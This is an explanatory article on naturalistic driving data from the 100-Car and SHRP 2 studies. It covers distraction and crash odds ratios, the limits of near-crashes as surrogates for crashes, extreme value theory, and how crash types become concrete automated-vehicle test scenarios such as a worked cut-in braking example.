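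The work required more than 100 reviewers, many of them students, who had to score at least 90% on a test. New reviewers could work no more than four hours a day because the task requires intense concentration. At least two people checked every crash and near-crash. In regular tests, reviewers agreed with an expert answer on 88% of the items for crashes and near-crashes, and on 92% to 93% for baselines.

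Reviewers were less consistent than average on some variables. When they coded the same crash or near-crash again about two months later, they gave the same answer less than 80% of the time for the event that started the conflict and for the driver's evasive manoeuvre. This matters for test design because the starting event largely determines the scenario and is the point from which reviewers time many other variables.

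### Do a few types dominate here too?

The 100-Car study sorted its events into 18 conflict types, most of which came from the accident types in the GES police database. The four most common types account for 87% of the crashes and 81% of the near-crashes. These totals are close to the 84% that Waymo's public page cites from police data, but the types included in them are quite different. The table combines some of the 18 types to make them easier to compare with the police groups.

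| Conflict | All crashes | Police-reported crashes | Near-crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead or behind | 27 (39%) | 8 | 450 (59%) |
| Single vehicle | 24 (35%) | 1 | 48 (6%) |
| Object in the road | 9 (13%) | 1 | 6 (1%) |
| Parked vehicle | 4 (6%) | 0 | 5 (1%) |
| Vehicle crossing or turning into the path | 2 (3%) | 2 | 85 (11%) |
| Animal | 2 (3%) | 0 | 10 (1%) |
| Vehicle alongside or merging | 1 (1%) | 0 | 121 (16%) |
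| Oncoming vehicle | 0 | 0 | 27 (4%) |
| Pedestrian | 0 | 0 | 6 (1%) |
| Other or unknown | 0 | 0 | 3 (under 1%) |
| Total | 69 | 12 | 761 |

The biggest difference is in crossing-path crashes, which happen at junctions and make up 24% of police-reported crashes nationally but only 3% of crashes in the 100-Car study. Much of the gap arises because the study counted very minor crashes. Of its 24 single-vehicle crashes, 18 were tyre strikes or other light contacts that no police database would include. Of the 12 crashes that police recorded, eight were rear-end crashes and two were crossing-path crashes. This is closer to the national pattern, but 12 crashes are too few to support a firmer conclusion.

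SHRP 2 data show a similar pattern. Ali and colleagues report that 57% of vehicles in non-fatal police-reported crashes were at a junction or driveway entrance, compared with 40% in SHRP 2 crashes and 29% in SHRP 2 near-crashes. The near-crash share is about the same as in ordinary driving, although turning vehicles are still over-represented, at 13% of near-crashes and 2% of baselines. Junction crashes tend to be more serious, so police may be more likely to record them, and the triggers may have missed some near-crashes at junctions.

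Naturalistic events are therefore about as concentrated as police-reported crashes, but a designer who ranked situations by them would place car-following and lane changes higher and junctions lower. Pedestrians would almost disappear from the list, because the 100-Car study recorded only six near-crashes and no crashes with them.

### Small crashes and wandering eyes

Hankey and colleagues grade 1,541 crashes by severity. Of these, 271 were probably serious enough to report to the police, though nobody knows how many drivers did so. Another 633 involved light contact or leaving the road with little or no damage, and 637 were low-risk tyre strikes. Clipping a kerb harms nobody, but it shows that the driver misjudged the car's path, and a company could test an automated vehicle for the same mistake.

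The recordings also add detail to "lead vehicle stopped", the most common scenario in police-reported crashes. In the 100-Car study, all 14 crashes in which the volunteer hit the car in front happened after that car had stopped, and in half of them it had been stopped for more than two seconds. Most of the near-crashes with a car in front happened while that car was still moving. Dingus and colleagues suggest that drivers cope fairly well when they are closing in slowly and the traffic does what they expect.

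Few of these drivers were tailgating. In 86% of the crashes involving a car in front, the gap was more than two seconds when the conflict began. Inattention contributed to 93% of these crashes. A realistic test based on them would therefore start the vehicle well behind a stopped car in its lane.

Across all types, inattention contributed to 78% of the crashes and 65% of the near-crashes, whereas earlier estimates for distraction had been around 25%. The researchers defined inattention broadly, including drowsiness, brief glances at nothing in particular, and looking in a mirror at the wrong moment. Drowsiness contributed to 12% of the crashes, compared with 2% to 4% in most estimates from crash databases.

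A camera aimed at the driver's face does not always show the eyes. For *Prevalence of Drowsy-Driving Crashes*, researchers for the AAA Foundation, an American road-safety charity, tried to measure drowsiness from the drivers' eyes in 905 SHRP 2 crashes. They had to drop 204, mainly because glare, dark glasses or poor video hid the eyes for too much of the time.

### How much distraction raises the odds of a crash

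The 100-Car percentages describe what drivers were doing before they crashed, but not how dangerous it was, because the 2006 analysis did not compare the crashes with ordinary driving. SHRP 2 made that comparison possible on a much larger scale. *Driver crash risk factors and prevalence evaluation using naturalistic driving data*, published in 2016 by Dingus, Guo and colleagues, compared 905 crashes that caused injury or property damage with baseline samples of ordinary driving.

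The usual measure is the odds ratio. Young, in *Adjusted Crash Odds Ratio Estimates of Driver Behavior Errors*, gives the counts needed to work one out for secondary tasks, meaning anything a driver does that is unrelated to driving, such as eating, using a phone or talking to a passenger:

| | Crashes | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| With a secondary task | 618 | 10,247 |
| Without a secondary task | 287 | 9,485 |
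| Odds (with ÷ without) | 2.15 | 1.08 |

Dividing 2.15 by 1.08 gives an odds ratio of about 2.0. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that secondary tasks were no more common before crashes than in ordinary driving. Researchers cannot calculate the chance of a crash directly from such a table, because they chose how many baselines to include. But crashes are so rare that the odds ratio closely approximates how many times more likely a crash is with a secondary task than without one.

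The published estimate for distraction is also 2.0, although the researchers compared distracted drivers with "model driving", meaning alert, attentive and sober driving. Drivers were doing a secondary task in 618 of the 905 crashes (68%). If secondary tasks really do double the risk, about half of those 618 crashes, or 34% of all 905, would not have happened without them.

TheScienceBreaker's *Distractions and emotions key factors in vehicle collisions* reports that nearly 90% of the crashes involved driver error, impairment or distraction. This figure calls for the same caution, because 52% of ordinary driving also involves a secondary task, so at least half of uneventful driving would meet the same description.

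Phones seem to be considerably riskier than the average distraction. Likelier's *Driver crash risk factors and prevalence evaluation using naturalistic driving data*, a web summary of the 2016 paper of the same title, lists odds ratios of 12.2 for dialling, 6.1 for texting, 4.8 for reaching for the phone and 2.2 for talking on it. The ratio for any handheld phone use is 3.6.

Other analyses also found that handling a phone is dangerous, but their estimates of the risk differ. In *Large naturalistic study provides new window on driver distraction*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, reported that drivers handling a phone had about five times the odds of crashing. It did not adjust this estimate for who was driving or where. It also found that talking on a phone raised the odds significantly once it excluded tyre strikes, so the result depends partly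 on what counts as a crash.

An analysis by the AAA Foundation found much lower figures, with an odds ratio of 2.22 for texting (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 4.63) and 1.83 for all tasks that involve looking at and handling a phone. The researchers compared each crash with matched baselines, which can control for conditions such as time of day, weather and road type. If people text more in conditions that are already dangerous, the odds ratio from an unmatched comparison will include some of that danger. Young reports that matching also lowered every estimate for secondary tasks in the 100-Car data.

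The direction of the effect is therefore fairly certain, but its exact size is not, and the size also varies between drivers. *Distracted driving and risk of road crashes among novice and experienced drivers* found an odds ratio of 8.32 for dialling among 42 newly licensed teenagers, with an interval from 2.83 to 24.42. That study counted near-crashes as well as crashes, so its figures are not directly comparable with those for crashes alone.

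Estimates of the risk from driving errors are even less certain. Virginia Tech's *Researchers determine driver risks using large-scale, crash-only naturalistic database* (2016) reports that travelling well above the speed limit multiplies the risk by about 13. Young got a similar figure but found that it probably combined two very different kinds of speeding. After separating them and excluding other errors, impairments and secondary tasks, he obtained an odds ratio of 5.4 for exceeding the speed limit and 71.5 for driving too fast for the conditions without exceeding it.

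Hindsight may partly explain why the second figure is so large. A reviewer can check a car's speed against the limit without knowing how the trip ended, but has to judge whether that speed was safe for the conditions. A reviewer who has just watched a car slide off a wet bend will probably say that it was going too fast, but might not comment on the same speed on the same bend in a baseline.

Engineers who simulate traffic need to know how common a behaviour is and how much it raises risk. The baselines suggest that simulated human drivers should be doing something besides driving about half the time. A simulation with only attentive drivers would expose an automated vehicle to too few late reactions by other drivers.

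### Who drove, where and when

Everyone in these studies volunteered, and the 100-Car researchers chose people who were likely to crash. Those drivers had 15 police-reported crashes in 2 million miles, or 7.5 per million miles. That is more than twice the national rate that Ali and colleagues give for non-fatal police-reported crashes, which is roughly three vehicles per million miles. The heavy traffic around Washington probably also raised the 100-Car rate. SHRP 2 is broader, but its crashes and near-crashes were still unevenly spread among drivers. *Crashing Left vs. Right*, which analysed an earlier version of the event data, found that about half of the 3,545 participants had neither.

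*Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) examined Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, where driverless services were operating. None of them was a SHRP 2 site, so speeds and gaps recorded in Buffalo or Bloomington may not suit robotaxi tests meant to reflect San Francisco's steep, crowded streets.

The data are also getting old. The newest SHRP 2 recordings are from 2013, before automatic emergency braking was common, and the 100-Car recordings are about a decade older. Both sets of recordings are still a reasonable guide to how quickly an attentive driver can brake, because the physics of stopping a car has not changed. People now use phones differently at the wheel, so the recordings are a weaker guide to how often drivers look away today.

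Newer recordings can fill some of these gaps. Scanlon and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Flannagan and others that used about 5.5 million miles of naturalistic driving in San Francisco, along with insurance and telematics data, to estimate how often human drivers have minor crashes there. The San Francisco driving data are more recent than SHRP 2's and come from a city where robotaxis operate, but they cover only about a sixth of the mileage.

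A drone or a roadside camera can record every vehicle on one stretch of road, including both cars in a conflict, but it cannot show what a driver was looking at, and it can follow each vehicle for only a few hundred metres. An ordinary dashcam travels with the car, but one that faces only forward misses the driver's eyes and any vehicle approaching from behind.

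## Whether near-crashes can stand in for serious crashes

SHRP 2 recorded about 7,000 near-crashes but only 76 crashes at its most severe level, so researchers who want to know how severe crashes begin have about 90 times as many near-crashes to study. Near-crashes are a good guide only if they have the same causes as crashes and occur in a stable ratio to them.

This assumption is older than in-car cameras. Heinrich, who studied industrial accidents, drew a triangle with 300 unsafe acts at the base, 29 minor injuries above them and one major injury at the top. If all three have the same causes, a factory that reduces unsafe acts will also reduce major injuries. Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, give an example in which the causes differ. Suppose workers often hurt their hands on a machine, and occasionally something falls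 from the roof and kills someone. The hand injuries are much more common, but studying them would not help prevent the deaths.

### Why the ratio has to be stable

The ratio of near-crashes to crashes must be stable because of how the odds ratio is calculated. Suppose that drivers were distracted in A crashes and not in B, and distracted in C baselines and not in D. The odds ratio is then (A × D) ÷ (B × C). If there are λ near-crashes for every crash, whether or not the driver was distracted, adding them multiplies both A and B by (1 + λ). These factors cancel, so the odds ratio stays the same, but the larger sample narrows the confidence interval.

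If the ratio differs between distracted and attentive drivers, the factors no longer cancel. Guo and colleagues show this with invented numbers, using 150 baselines of which 50 involve distraction:

| Events included | Distracted | Not distracted | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 crashes only | 10 | 5 | 4.0 (1.35–11.79) |
| Plus 45 near-crashes, 3 per crash for everyone | 40 | 20 | 4.0 (2.13–7.52) |
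| Plus 45 near-crashes, 1.5 per distracted crash and 6 per other crash | 25 | 35 | 1.43 (0.77–2.63) |

In the last row, a fourfold risk has shrunk so much that it would no longer count as significant. This could easily happen with real data, because attentive drivers are more likely to brake in time and turn a crash into a near-crash.

### What the 100-Car data show

Guo and colleagues compared the 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes from the 100-Car study and found several similarities. No contributing factor appeared only in crashes. The average number of contributing factors was almost the same, at 2.04 for crashes and 2.14 for near-crashes. Drivers with more near-crashes also had more crashes, and the expected number of crashes rose by 23% with each additional near-crash.

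The numbers of crashes and near-crashes also rose and fell together across types of weather, lighting and road surface, with R-squared values of 0.97 to 0.99 (1 would be a perfect straight line). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most driving takes place on dry roads, so most crashes and near-crashes happen there too. With only four types of surface and one so far above the rest, almost any data would give a good fit.

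The ratio itself varies enormously:

| Conflict | Crashes | Near-crashes | Near-crashes per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 69 | 761 | 11 |
| Vehicle in the next lane | 1 | 115 | 115 |
| Vehicle ahead | 15 | 380 | 25 |
| Vehicle ahead, dry road | 8 | 334 | 42 |
| Vehicle ahead, road not dry | 7 | 46 | 7 |
| Vehicle behind | 12 | 70 | 6 |
| Single vehicle | 24 | 48 | 2 |

The study recorded 15 crashes with a vehicle ahead and 24 single-vehicle crashes, whereas applying the overall ratio of 11 near-crashes per crash to each type would give about 35 and four.

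The ratio also varies within the rear-end type. The report's appendix lists 160 near-crashes and no crashes in which the car ahead was slowing down. When the car ahead had been stopped for more than two seconds, there were 44 near-crashes and seven crashes. Four volunteers were hit from behind after they had been stopped for that long, like the driver at the red light in the earlier example, but the study recorded no near-crashes of this kind.

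Crashes and near-crashes differ most clearly in what drivers did at the last moment. In conflicts with a vehicle ahead, the volunteer driver reacted in all 377 near-crashes where reviewers could tell, but in only five of 14 crashes. Guo and colleagues do not count this as a difference in causes, because they treat the reaction as determining how a conflict ends rather than how it starts.

They also calculated odds ratios with and without the near-crashes:

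| Factor | Crashes only (95% interval) | Crashes and near-crashes (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness | 7.12 (3.94–12.87) | 4.32 (3.48–5.36) |
| Complex secondary task | 5.58 (2.23–13.98) | 4.29 (3.11–5.91) |
| Road not dry | 3.11 (1.81–5.33) | 1.56 (1.28–1.90) |
| Bad weather | 1.79 (0.89–3.63) | 1.12 (0.87–1.44) |
| Not daylight | 1.40 (0.86–2.28) | 1.21 (1.04–1.40) |

Adding near-crashes lowered all five estimates, so Guo and colleagues consider the combined figures conservative but still useful for identifying dangerous factors when crashes are scarce. That is reasonable for research into whether drowsiness is dangerous, but an engineer using the combined figures to decide how many tests to run on wet roads would see only half the risk. Including near-crashes can also exaggerate risk. Steady but fairly dense traffic accounts for 25% of the near-crashes and 10% of the crashes,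 so it would look more dangerous than it is.

### From minor crashes to serious ones

Only 12 of the 69 crashes were reported to the police, so even if near-crashes had matched all 69 perfectly, they might have been a poor guide to fatal crashes. Knipling makes this objection in *Naturalistic Driving Events*, mainly with data on trucks. Crashes that killed or clearly injured someone made up 11% of police-reported truck crashes but 80% to 90% of the harm, and they differed from the rest. Head-on crashes in which a passenger vehicle had crossed the centre of the road made up 0.2% of damage-only truck crashes but 17.7% of fatal ones.

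Knipling also compared 915 events from a naturalistic truck study with a federal investigation of truck crashes that caused death or injury. The events included conflicts milder than near-crashes.

| Feature | Naturalistic events | Injury and fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver made no attempt to avoid the crash | 1.5% | 43.8% |
| Truck hit, or would have hit, a vehicle from behind | 43.1% | 12.3% |
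| Truck driver mainly responsible | 80.9% | 55.3% |
| Truck driver asleep | 0.1% | 3.8% |

These gaps probably arise in part because researchers find events by searching the data for sudden movements, and a driver who is asleep may make none until the truck hits something. In another truck study that Knipling cites, events were 1.9 times as likely when drivers were less drowsy. An analyst who measured the danger of fatigue by counting events would conclude that tired drivers are safer.

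When Knipling went back to the 100-Car figures, he found that near-crashes and crashes had almost the same distribution of weather, with a correlation of 0.99. The correlation was 0.44 for the type of conflict and only 0.18 for the event that started it. In other words, the two kinds of event happened in similar conditions but usually began differently. (He also cites a correlation of 0.21 between drivers' crashes and near-crashes, but this is a misreading. The 0.21 is the regression coefficient behind the 23% increase above.)

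Knipling rejects the decision to leave drivers' reactions out of the causes, since absent or faulty reactions accounted for 65% of known driver errors in the truck investigation. He is right about crashes with human drivers, but the point matters less when engineers use a near-crash as a test, because they want to measure the automated vehicle's own reaction. A near-crash in which a human braked just in time can therefore be a good test. The bigger problem is that a collection of such tests will contain too many situations that people usually escape and too few that kill them.

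Knipling accepts near-crashes for narrower purposes, such as using hard braking to study rear-end crashes in traffic. Other researchers are more positive. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes*, a study from Virginia Tech, rated near-crashes by severity, compared them with crashes and concluded that they can inform models of moderate- and high-severity events. *Crashes and crash‐surrogate events* replaced the fixed ratio with one that varies with the circumstances of each event. The predicted number of crashes was reasonably close to the actual number, though the researchers had only 13 crashes and 38 near-crashes.

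### How extreme value theory gets from close calls to crashes

Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics that hydrologists and other scientists use to estimate how often very rare events will happen, including events more extreme than any on record. In traffic, researchers use it to estimate how often a near-crash will become a crash, based on how close each near-crash came to a collision. This method doesn't need a fixed ratio of near-crashes to crashes.

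Farah and Azevedo (2017), in *Safety analysis of passing maneuvers using extreme value theory*, applied it to 100 people in a driving simulator, who overtook slower cars on a two-lane road with oncoming traffic. The method works like this:

1. Measure how close each manoeuvre came to a crash. The researchers used time to collision, which is the time until two vehicles would meet if both kept their present speed and course. They measured it between the overtaking car and the oncoming car at the end of each manoeuvre.
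2. Put a minus sign in front, so that closer calls have higher values. A time of 1.2 seconds becomes −1.2, a time of 0.3 seconds becomes −0.3, and a crash is anything that reaches zero.
3. Keep only the close calls. There were 463 with a time to collision under 1.5 seconds, not counting actual collisions.
4. Fit a curve to them. The usual one is G(x) = exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}, which gives the probability that a close call stays below x. Here μ sets where the values cluster, σ how widely they spread, and ξ how quickly the most extreme values die away.
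5. Extend the curve to zero. The probability of a crash is 1 − G(0).

The fitted values were μ = −0.993, σ = 0.383 and ξ = −0.236, which give a crash probability of 1.79% per close call. The researchers used no crashes to fit the curve, but the prediction was accurate. The drivers had nine collisions, or 1.91% of the 472 close calls and collisions together.

The same curve was less accurate on new data. When another 100 people drove in the simulator, with more varied traffic speeds, it predicted three collisions, but nine occurred. Farah and Azevedo also tried a version of the method that uses only values beyond a chosen threshold, and the result depended heavily on the threshold. A threshold of 0.25 seconds gave a collision rate of 0.63% of all overtaking manoeuvres, close to the actual 0.70%, but a threshold of 1.5 seconds gave 0.05%. By the standard checks, the best thresholds were between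 about 0.5 and 1.1 seconds, but these predicted about a third of the actual rate or less. A developer with no crashes to compare against would therefore have had little reason to choose 0.25 seconds.

Predictions from near-crashes failed much worse for real rear-end crashes. Jonasson, Rootzén and Zholud, in *Selection bias in naturalistic driving studies*, used the 100-Car recordings, where the radar was good enough to measure time to collision in only 29 of 384 near-crashes with a car ahead. Their fitted curve gives each event about a 1 in 4,400 chance of becoming a crash. That predicts 0.09 crashes over roughly 400 events, but the 100-Car study recorded 14.

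The 95% interval for the prediction, 0.07 to 0.09, looks far too narrow for a curve based on 29 points. Changing only ξ, from −0.10 to +0.15, would raise the prediction to about six, which is still less than half the true number. The researchers found a good reason for the mismatch. All 29 near-crashes happened at higher speeds, so the curve was predicting fast rear-end crashes, whereas all but two of the actual crashes were slow ones in stop-start traffic.

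*Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies* (Jonasson and Rootzen, 2014) confirmed the discrepancy with two methods. It also concluded that these rear-end crashes have little relevance for improving traffic safety. The near-crashes in the 100-Car study may therefore resemble serious rear-end crashes more closely than the minor crashes it recorded do, but the study has too few serious crashes to check this.

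Farah and Azevedo suggest that overtaking crashes are easier to predict because an overtaking driver is watching the oncoming car and may misjudge the gap by a little or a lot. The outcomes therefore range continuously from close calls to crashes. A driver looking at a phone may not brake at all. The resulting crash differs in kind from a near-crash, and a curve fitted to drivers who braked may not predict it.

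Extreme value theory could greatly reduce the distance a fleet of autonomous vehicles has to drive to show that its crashes are rare, as *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation* (2017) explains. *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory* (2017) applied the method to a field test of 250,000 km and got reasonable estimates when compared with rear-end crash statistics. But an automated system can fail abruptly. If its software occasionally does not detect a stopped lorry, the record may show thousands of comfortable stops and then a crash at full speed, with few close calls in between.

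### Turns at junctions, from ordinary driving to fatal crashes

Ali and colleagues provide a simple numerical test of the stable ratio. They measured how often turns at junctions appear at five levels of severity:

| Record | What they counted | Share with a turn at a junction |
|---|---|---|
| SHRP 2 baselines | Stretches of driving in which the volunteer turned | 2.3% |
| SHRP 2 near-crashes | Events in which the volunteer or another driver turned | 12.7% |
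| SHRP 2 crashes | Events in which the volunteer or another driver turned | 19.4% |
| Non-fatal police-reported crashes | Vehicles in crashes that involved a turn | 27.3% |
| Fatal crashes | Vehicles in crashes that involved a turn | 13.3% |

The ratio of near-crashes to crashes varies by crash type. There are 2.3 near-crashes per crash for turns at junctions and 3.9 for everything else, so turns make up a smaller share of near-crashes than of crashes. Both figures come from the same study and use the same definition of a turn, so definitions cannot explain the difference. It might instead be due to the search's bias towards hard braking.

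Differences in definitions are also unlikely to explain the drop from 27.3% to 13.3% between non-fatal and fatal crashes, because both figures come from counting vehicles in police records in the same way. Turning vehicles usually move slowly, which probably makes their crashes less deadly.

Definitions matter more for the other two steps. The baselines leave out other drivers' turns, so part of the rise from 2.3% to 12.7% comes from including them. The SHRP 2 crash figures count events, while the police-reported figures count vehicles. Suppose 20 crashes in 100 involve a turn and two vehicles each, and the other 80 involve 1.3 vehicles on average. Crashes with a turn would then account for 20% of crashes but 28% of vehicles, a gap about as large as the one in the table. The kinds of crash also differ, since SHRP 2 counts tyre strikes.

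These differences have a large effect on the makeup of a test set. A designer who allocated 1,000 tests in proportion to the baselines would devote 23 to turns at junctions, compared with 127 if the tests followed near-crashes and 273 if they followed non-fatal police-reported crashes. Most of the tests based on the baselines would cover easy driving. Weighting by non-fatal crashes would devote many tests to turns and leave fewer for situations that kill more people.

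Turning cases make up almost the same share of near-crashes (12.7%) as of fatal crashes (13.3%), but they occur in different conditions. About 9% of the turning cases in the fatal data happened in the dark on unlit roads, compared with about 1% in the near-crash data. Motorcycles and heavy vehicles are also much more common in the fatal crashes. A designer who relied on near-crashes could therefore include the right number of turning tests but too few that involve unlit roads at night, motorcycles or heavy vehicles.

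### Making artificial crashes from near-crashes

When engineers have too few recorded crashes, they can try to create more in simulation. They replace the driver in a recorded near-crash with a model that does not react, and let the vehicles collide. This seems promising because many drivers in real crashes do not react either.

In *Towards More Reliable Pre-Crash Virtual Safety Assessment*, a thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Olleja (2024) generated artificial crashes from near-crashes and everyday driving and compared them with reconstructions of real crashes. He then added automatic emergency braking to each set to see how many crashes it would prevent or make less severe. The artificial crashes were very different from the real ones and less severe, and he advises against using either kind of data to generate crashes in this way.

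An unresponsive driver can still produce a mild crash. For example, if the car in front slows from 30 mph to 25 mph and the driver behind stays at 30 mph, the cars collide at a difference of only 5 mph. To produce a severe crash, the simulation would need a much larger difference in speed, which a recording of ordinary traffic may not contain. A braking system that performs well in such mild collisions may do much worse when a car approaches stationary traffic at full speed.

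Reconstructions from in-depth crash databases are a better source of data on serious crashes. Investigators compile them from detailed studies of individual crashes, and some include each road user's path over about the last five seconds before the crash. Olleja notes that the reconstructions rely on several assumptions and cover only a small part of driving, so naturalistic data remain useful for the rest.

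### Combining and reweighting the sources

Knipling proposes weighting naturalistic events to make them more representative. Researchers would first decide which crashes they want to study, then weight each event so that the whole collection matches those crashes, and finally check the match on features not used to set the weights.

Turning events make up 12.7% of SHRP 2 near-crashes but 27.3% of non-fatal police-reported crashes. To make the near-crashes match that share, an analyst would count each turning event 2.15 times (27.3 ÷ 12.7) and every other event 0.83 times (72.7 ÷ 87.3). The same method could adjust for darkness, road type or the kind of vehicle involved, but each extra feature divides the data into smaller groups, and a few unusual events may end up with very large weights.

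Weighting the recorded near-crashes cannot make up for types of event that are missing from the data. For example, the 100-Car study has no near-crashes in which another driver almost hit a volunteer's car that had been stationary for more than two seconds. Weighting also changes how much a gentle near-crash counts without making it more severe.

Ali and colleagues use weights only to adjust their SHRP 2 crash rates for differences between the volunteers and the US population. They plan to use the SHRP 2 recordings to fill in the motion missing from police records, and have found more than 2.1 million turns in them, each with measurements such as speed and sideways acceleration. An engineer could take the layout, lighting and type of vehicle from a fatal left-turn crash and choose the turning speed from the recordings. The speed of the oncoming vehicle largely determines how hard the impact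 is, so a reconstruction of a similar severe crash would be a safer source for that speed than ordinary driving.

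## Turning a crash type into a test that can be run

To turn a crash type into a test, an engineer has to specify it in numbers. Lane-change crashes, for example, make up about 12% of police-reported crashes in the United States, but the engineer also needs to know how fast to drive the test car and how close another car should be when it moves across. Researchers and regulators commonly work out such details in three stages, which come from a German project called PEGASUS. *Open Problems in Engineering and Quality Assurance of Safety Critical Machine Learning* (2018) says that vehicle makers, suppliers, certification bodies and research institutes set up the project to agree on standard ways of testing automated driving.

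### Three levels of description

Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, define the three levels as follows:

1. A functional scenario describes a situation in words, such as "a car follows a truck round a bend on a two-lane motorway".
2. A logical scenario replaces the words with measurable quantities and gives each one a range. The bend gets a range of radii, and "follows" becomes a rule that the truck must be further along the road than the car.
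3. A concrete scenario has a single value for each quantity.

Engineers need more than one level because they use scenarios for conflicting purposes. Early in a project, experts discussing what could go wrong need descriptions they can read. A simulator needs exact values in a format it can process, which people find very hard to follow. The logical scenario connects the two through ranges of values, which also define the conditions the vehicle has to handle. *Specification-Guided Critical Scenario Identification for Automated Driving* (2023) adds a fourth level, the abstract scenario, which expresses the functional scenario in a formal language that a computer can read.

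Engineers can run only concrete scenarios, and even these are not complete tests. Menzel and colleagues point out that a test also needs the behaviour expected of the vehicle and the test equipment. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021), a collection of concrete scenarios extracted from recorded motorway traffic, notes that a concrete scenario omits what the vehicle under test will do. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) separates scenarios that fix whole trajectories from those that fix only attributes, such as a starting speed, to try to clear up some confusion over the word "concrete". A test cannot fix the whole trajectory of the vehicle under test, because that is what the engineer wants to find out.

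### A cut-in, from words to braking

A cut-in is a lane change into the space just ahead of another vehicle. *An Approach for the Selection and Description of Elements* (Rao, Deosthale and colleagues, 2021), a report for NHTSA, describes a cut-in at all three levels. In its functional scenario, the test car is following another vehicle when a car from the next lane moves into the gap between them and brakes. The table shows some of the ranges in its logical scenario, next to a simpler concrete scenario in which the car cutting in does not brake.

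| Quantity | Logical scenario (NHTSA) | Concrete scenario (worked example) |
|---|---|---|
| Test car's speed | Speed limits from 15 to 70 mph | 25 m/s (56 mph) |
| Other car's speed | 5 to 80 mph, and from 40 mph slower to 20 mph faster than the test car | 18 m/s (40 mph) |
| Gap between them | 0 to 20 m when the lane change starts | 21 m when the other car enters the lane |
| Other car's braking during the lane change | 0 to 0.3 g | None |
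| Other car's braking afterwards | 0.1 to 1.5 g | None |
| Friction coefficient of the road | 0.1 to 1 | Dry road, about 0.8 |

In the worked example, the closing speed v is 25 − 18 = 7 m/s and the gap d is 21 m, so the time to collision is 21 ÷ 7 = 3 seconds. The braking needed to avoid a crash depends on the reaction time t:

1. Until the test car reacts, it keeps its speed and the gap shrinks by vt. That leaves d − vt.
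2. The test car then brakes at a constant rate a. It does not have to stop, only to slow to 18 m/s. While it does so, it gains another v²/(2a) on the car in front.
3. The cars just avoid touching if this distance equals the remaining gap, so v²/(2a) = d − vt. Rearranging gives a = v²/(2(d − vt)).

| Reaction time | Gap left when braking starts | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 17.5 m | 1.4 m/s² |
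| 2.0 s | 7.0 m | 3.5 m/s² |
| 2.5 s | 3.5 m | 7.0 m/s² |

The first figure is gentle braking that a passenger might hardly notice, and the last is an emergency stop hard enough to set off SHRP 2's hard-braking trigger of about 6.4 m/s². The half-second difference between the second and third rows doubles the braking needed, so the same concrete scenario can be easy for one vehicle and almost impossible for another.

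The formula assumes that the brakes work at full strength immediately, that the test car stays in its lane and that the other car keeps its speed. If the other car instead brakes at 0.3 g from the moment it enters the lane, a test car that reacts in 0.5 seconds has to brake at about 5.0 m/s² rather than 1.4 m/s², and one that reacts in 2 seconds cannot avoid a collision by braking.

The 21 m gap is just outside NHTSA's range, which stops at 20 m. At a closing speed of 40 mph, the highest in the table, even a 40 m gap would require braking at more than 7 m/s² after a one-second reaction. An engineer who kept to the 20 m limit would therefore miss some difficult cut-ins at high closing speeds. Rao and colleagues offer their ranges only as a starting point.

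### Which record supplies which value

No single source contains all the values for the cut-in:

| Part of the test | Best source |
|---|---|
| Road layout, speed limit, lighting, weather and types of vehicle | Police-reported crash data |
| Both cars' speeds, the gap and the length of the lane change | Naturalistic recordings, from the car's own speed and its radar |
| How hard the other car brakes | Naturalistic near-crashes, or reconstructions for severe crashes |
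| A human driver's reaction time, for comparison | Naturalistic video |
| The automated vehicle's reaction time | Neither, because the test measures it |

Older test designs relied on police data alone. Najm and Smith recommended a lane-change test at 35 to 60 mph on a straight, level road in daylight and clear weather. They linked it to 103,000 crashes a year in which a light vehicle hit another while moving to the right. They described speed by the posted limit and whether the driver was speeding, and their summary of the test does not specify the gap between the cars.

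Their test also reverses the roles in Rao and colleagues' test, where another driver changes lanes and the equipped car has to respond. They were designing tests for a system that warns drivers, so their equipped car makes the lane change. An automated vehicle needs both tests, because it will change lanes itself and other drivers will cut in front of it.

### How Virginia Tech combines the sources

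The procedure that Ali and colleagues use to combine the two sources has seven steps, shown here for turns at junctions:

1. Define the scenario separately in each source. In the police data, the researchers select vehicles in crashes whose codes show both a junction and a turn. They use similar codes to select SHRP 2 crashes, near-crashes and baselines.
2. Search the uncoded recordings. No reviewer has labelled most ordinary trips, so an algorithm looks for turns. It measures how far the car rotated, how its satellite heading changed and the angle between the two roads on a digital map. The map must also show that at least three stretches of road meet there, which helps to exclude ordinary bends.
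3. Measure each turn. The researchers plotted the distributions of speed, rotation and sideways acceleration across the 2.1 million turns.
4. Group the static features, which are the parts of the scene that stay fixed, such as the number of lanes and whether the junction has traffic lights.
5. Group the dynamic features, which are the road users, their initial states, their actions and the events that trigger those actions.
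6. Select combinations of these features and work out the distribution of each parameter. Engineers can then draw individual test cases from the distributions.
7. Write each case as two files. An OpenDRIVE file describes the road, and an OpenSCENARIO file describes what the road users do on it. A simulator can load both.

For the cut-in, the OpenDRIVE file would contain a road with at least two lanes in the same direction. The OpenSCENARIO file would contain the cars, their starting speeds of 25 and 18 m/s, and an instruction for the second car to change lanes at a point that leaves a 21 m gap.

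Finding enough recorded cut-ins to set those values would probably be harder than finding enough turns. A volunteer's turn shows up clearly in the movement of the volunteer's own car, but another driver makes the cut-in, so the search would depend on radar, which sometimes loses the other vehicle.

The procedure's main advantage is that it can preserve relationships between values. Ali and colleagues plotted sideways acceleration against speed and found that left and right turns have similar peak accelerations but usually reach them at different speeds. An engineer who pooled all the turns and then chose speed and acceleration separately would create some turns that people rarely make.

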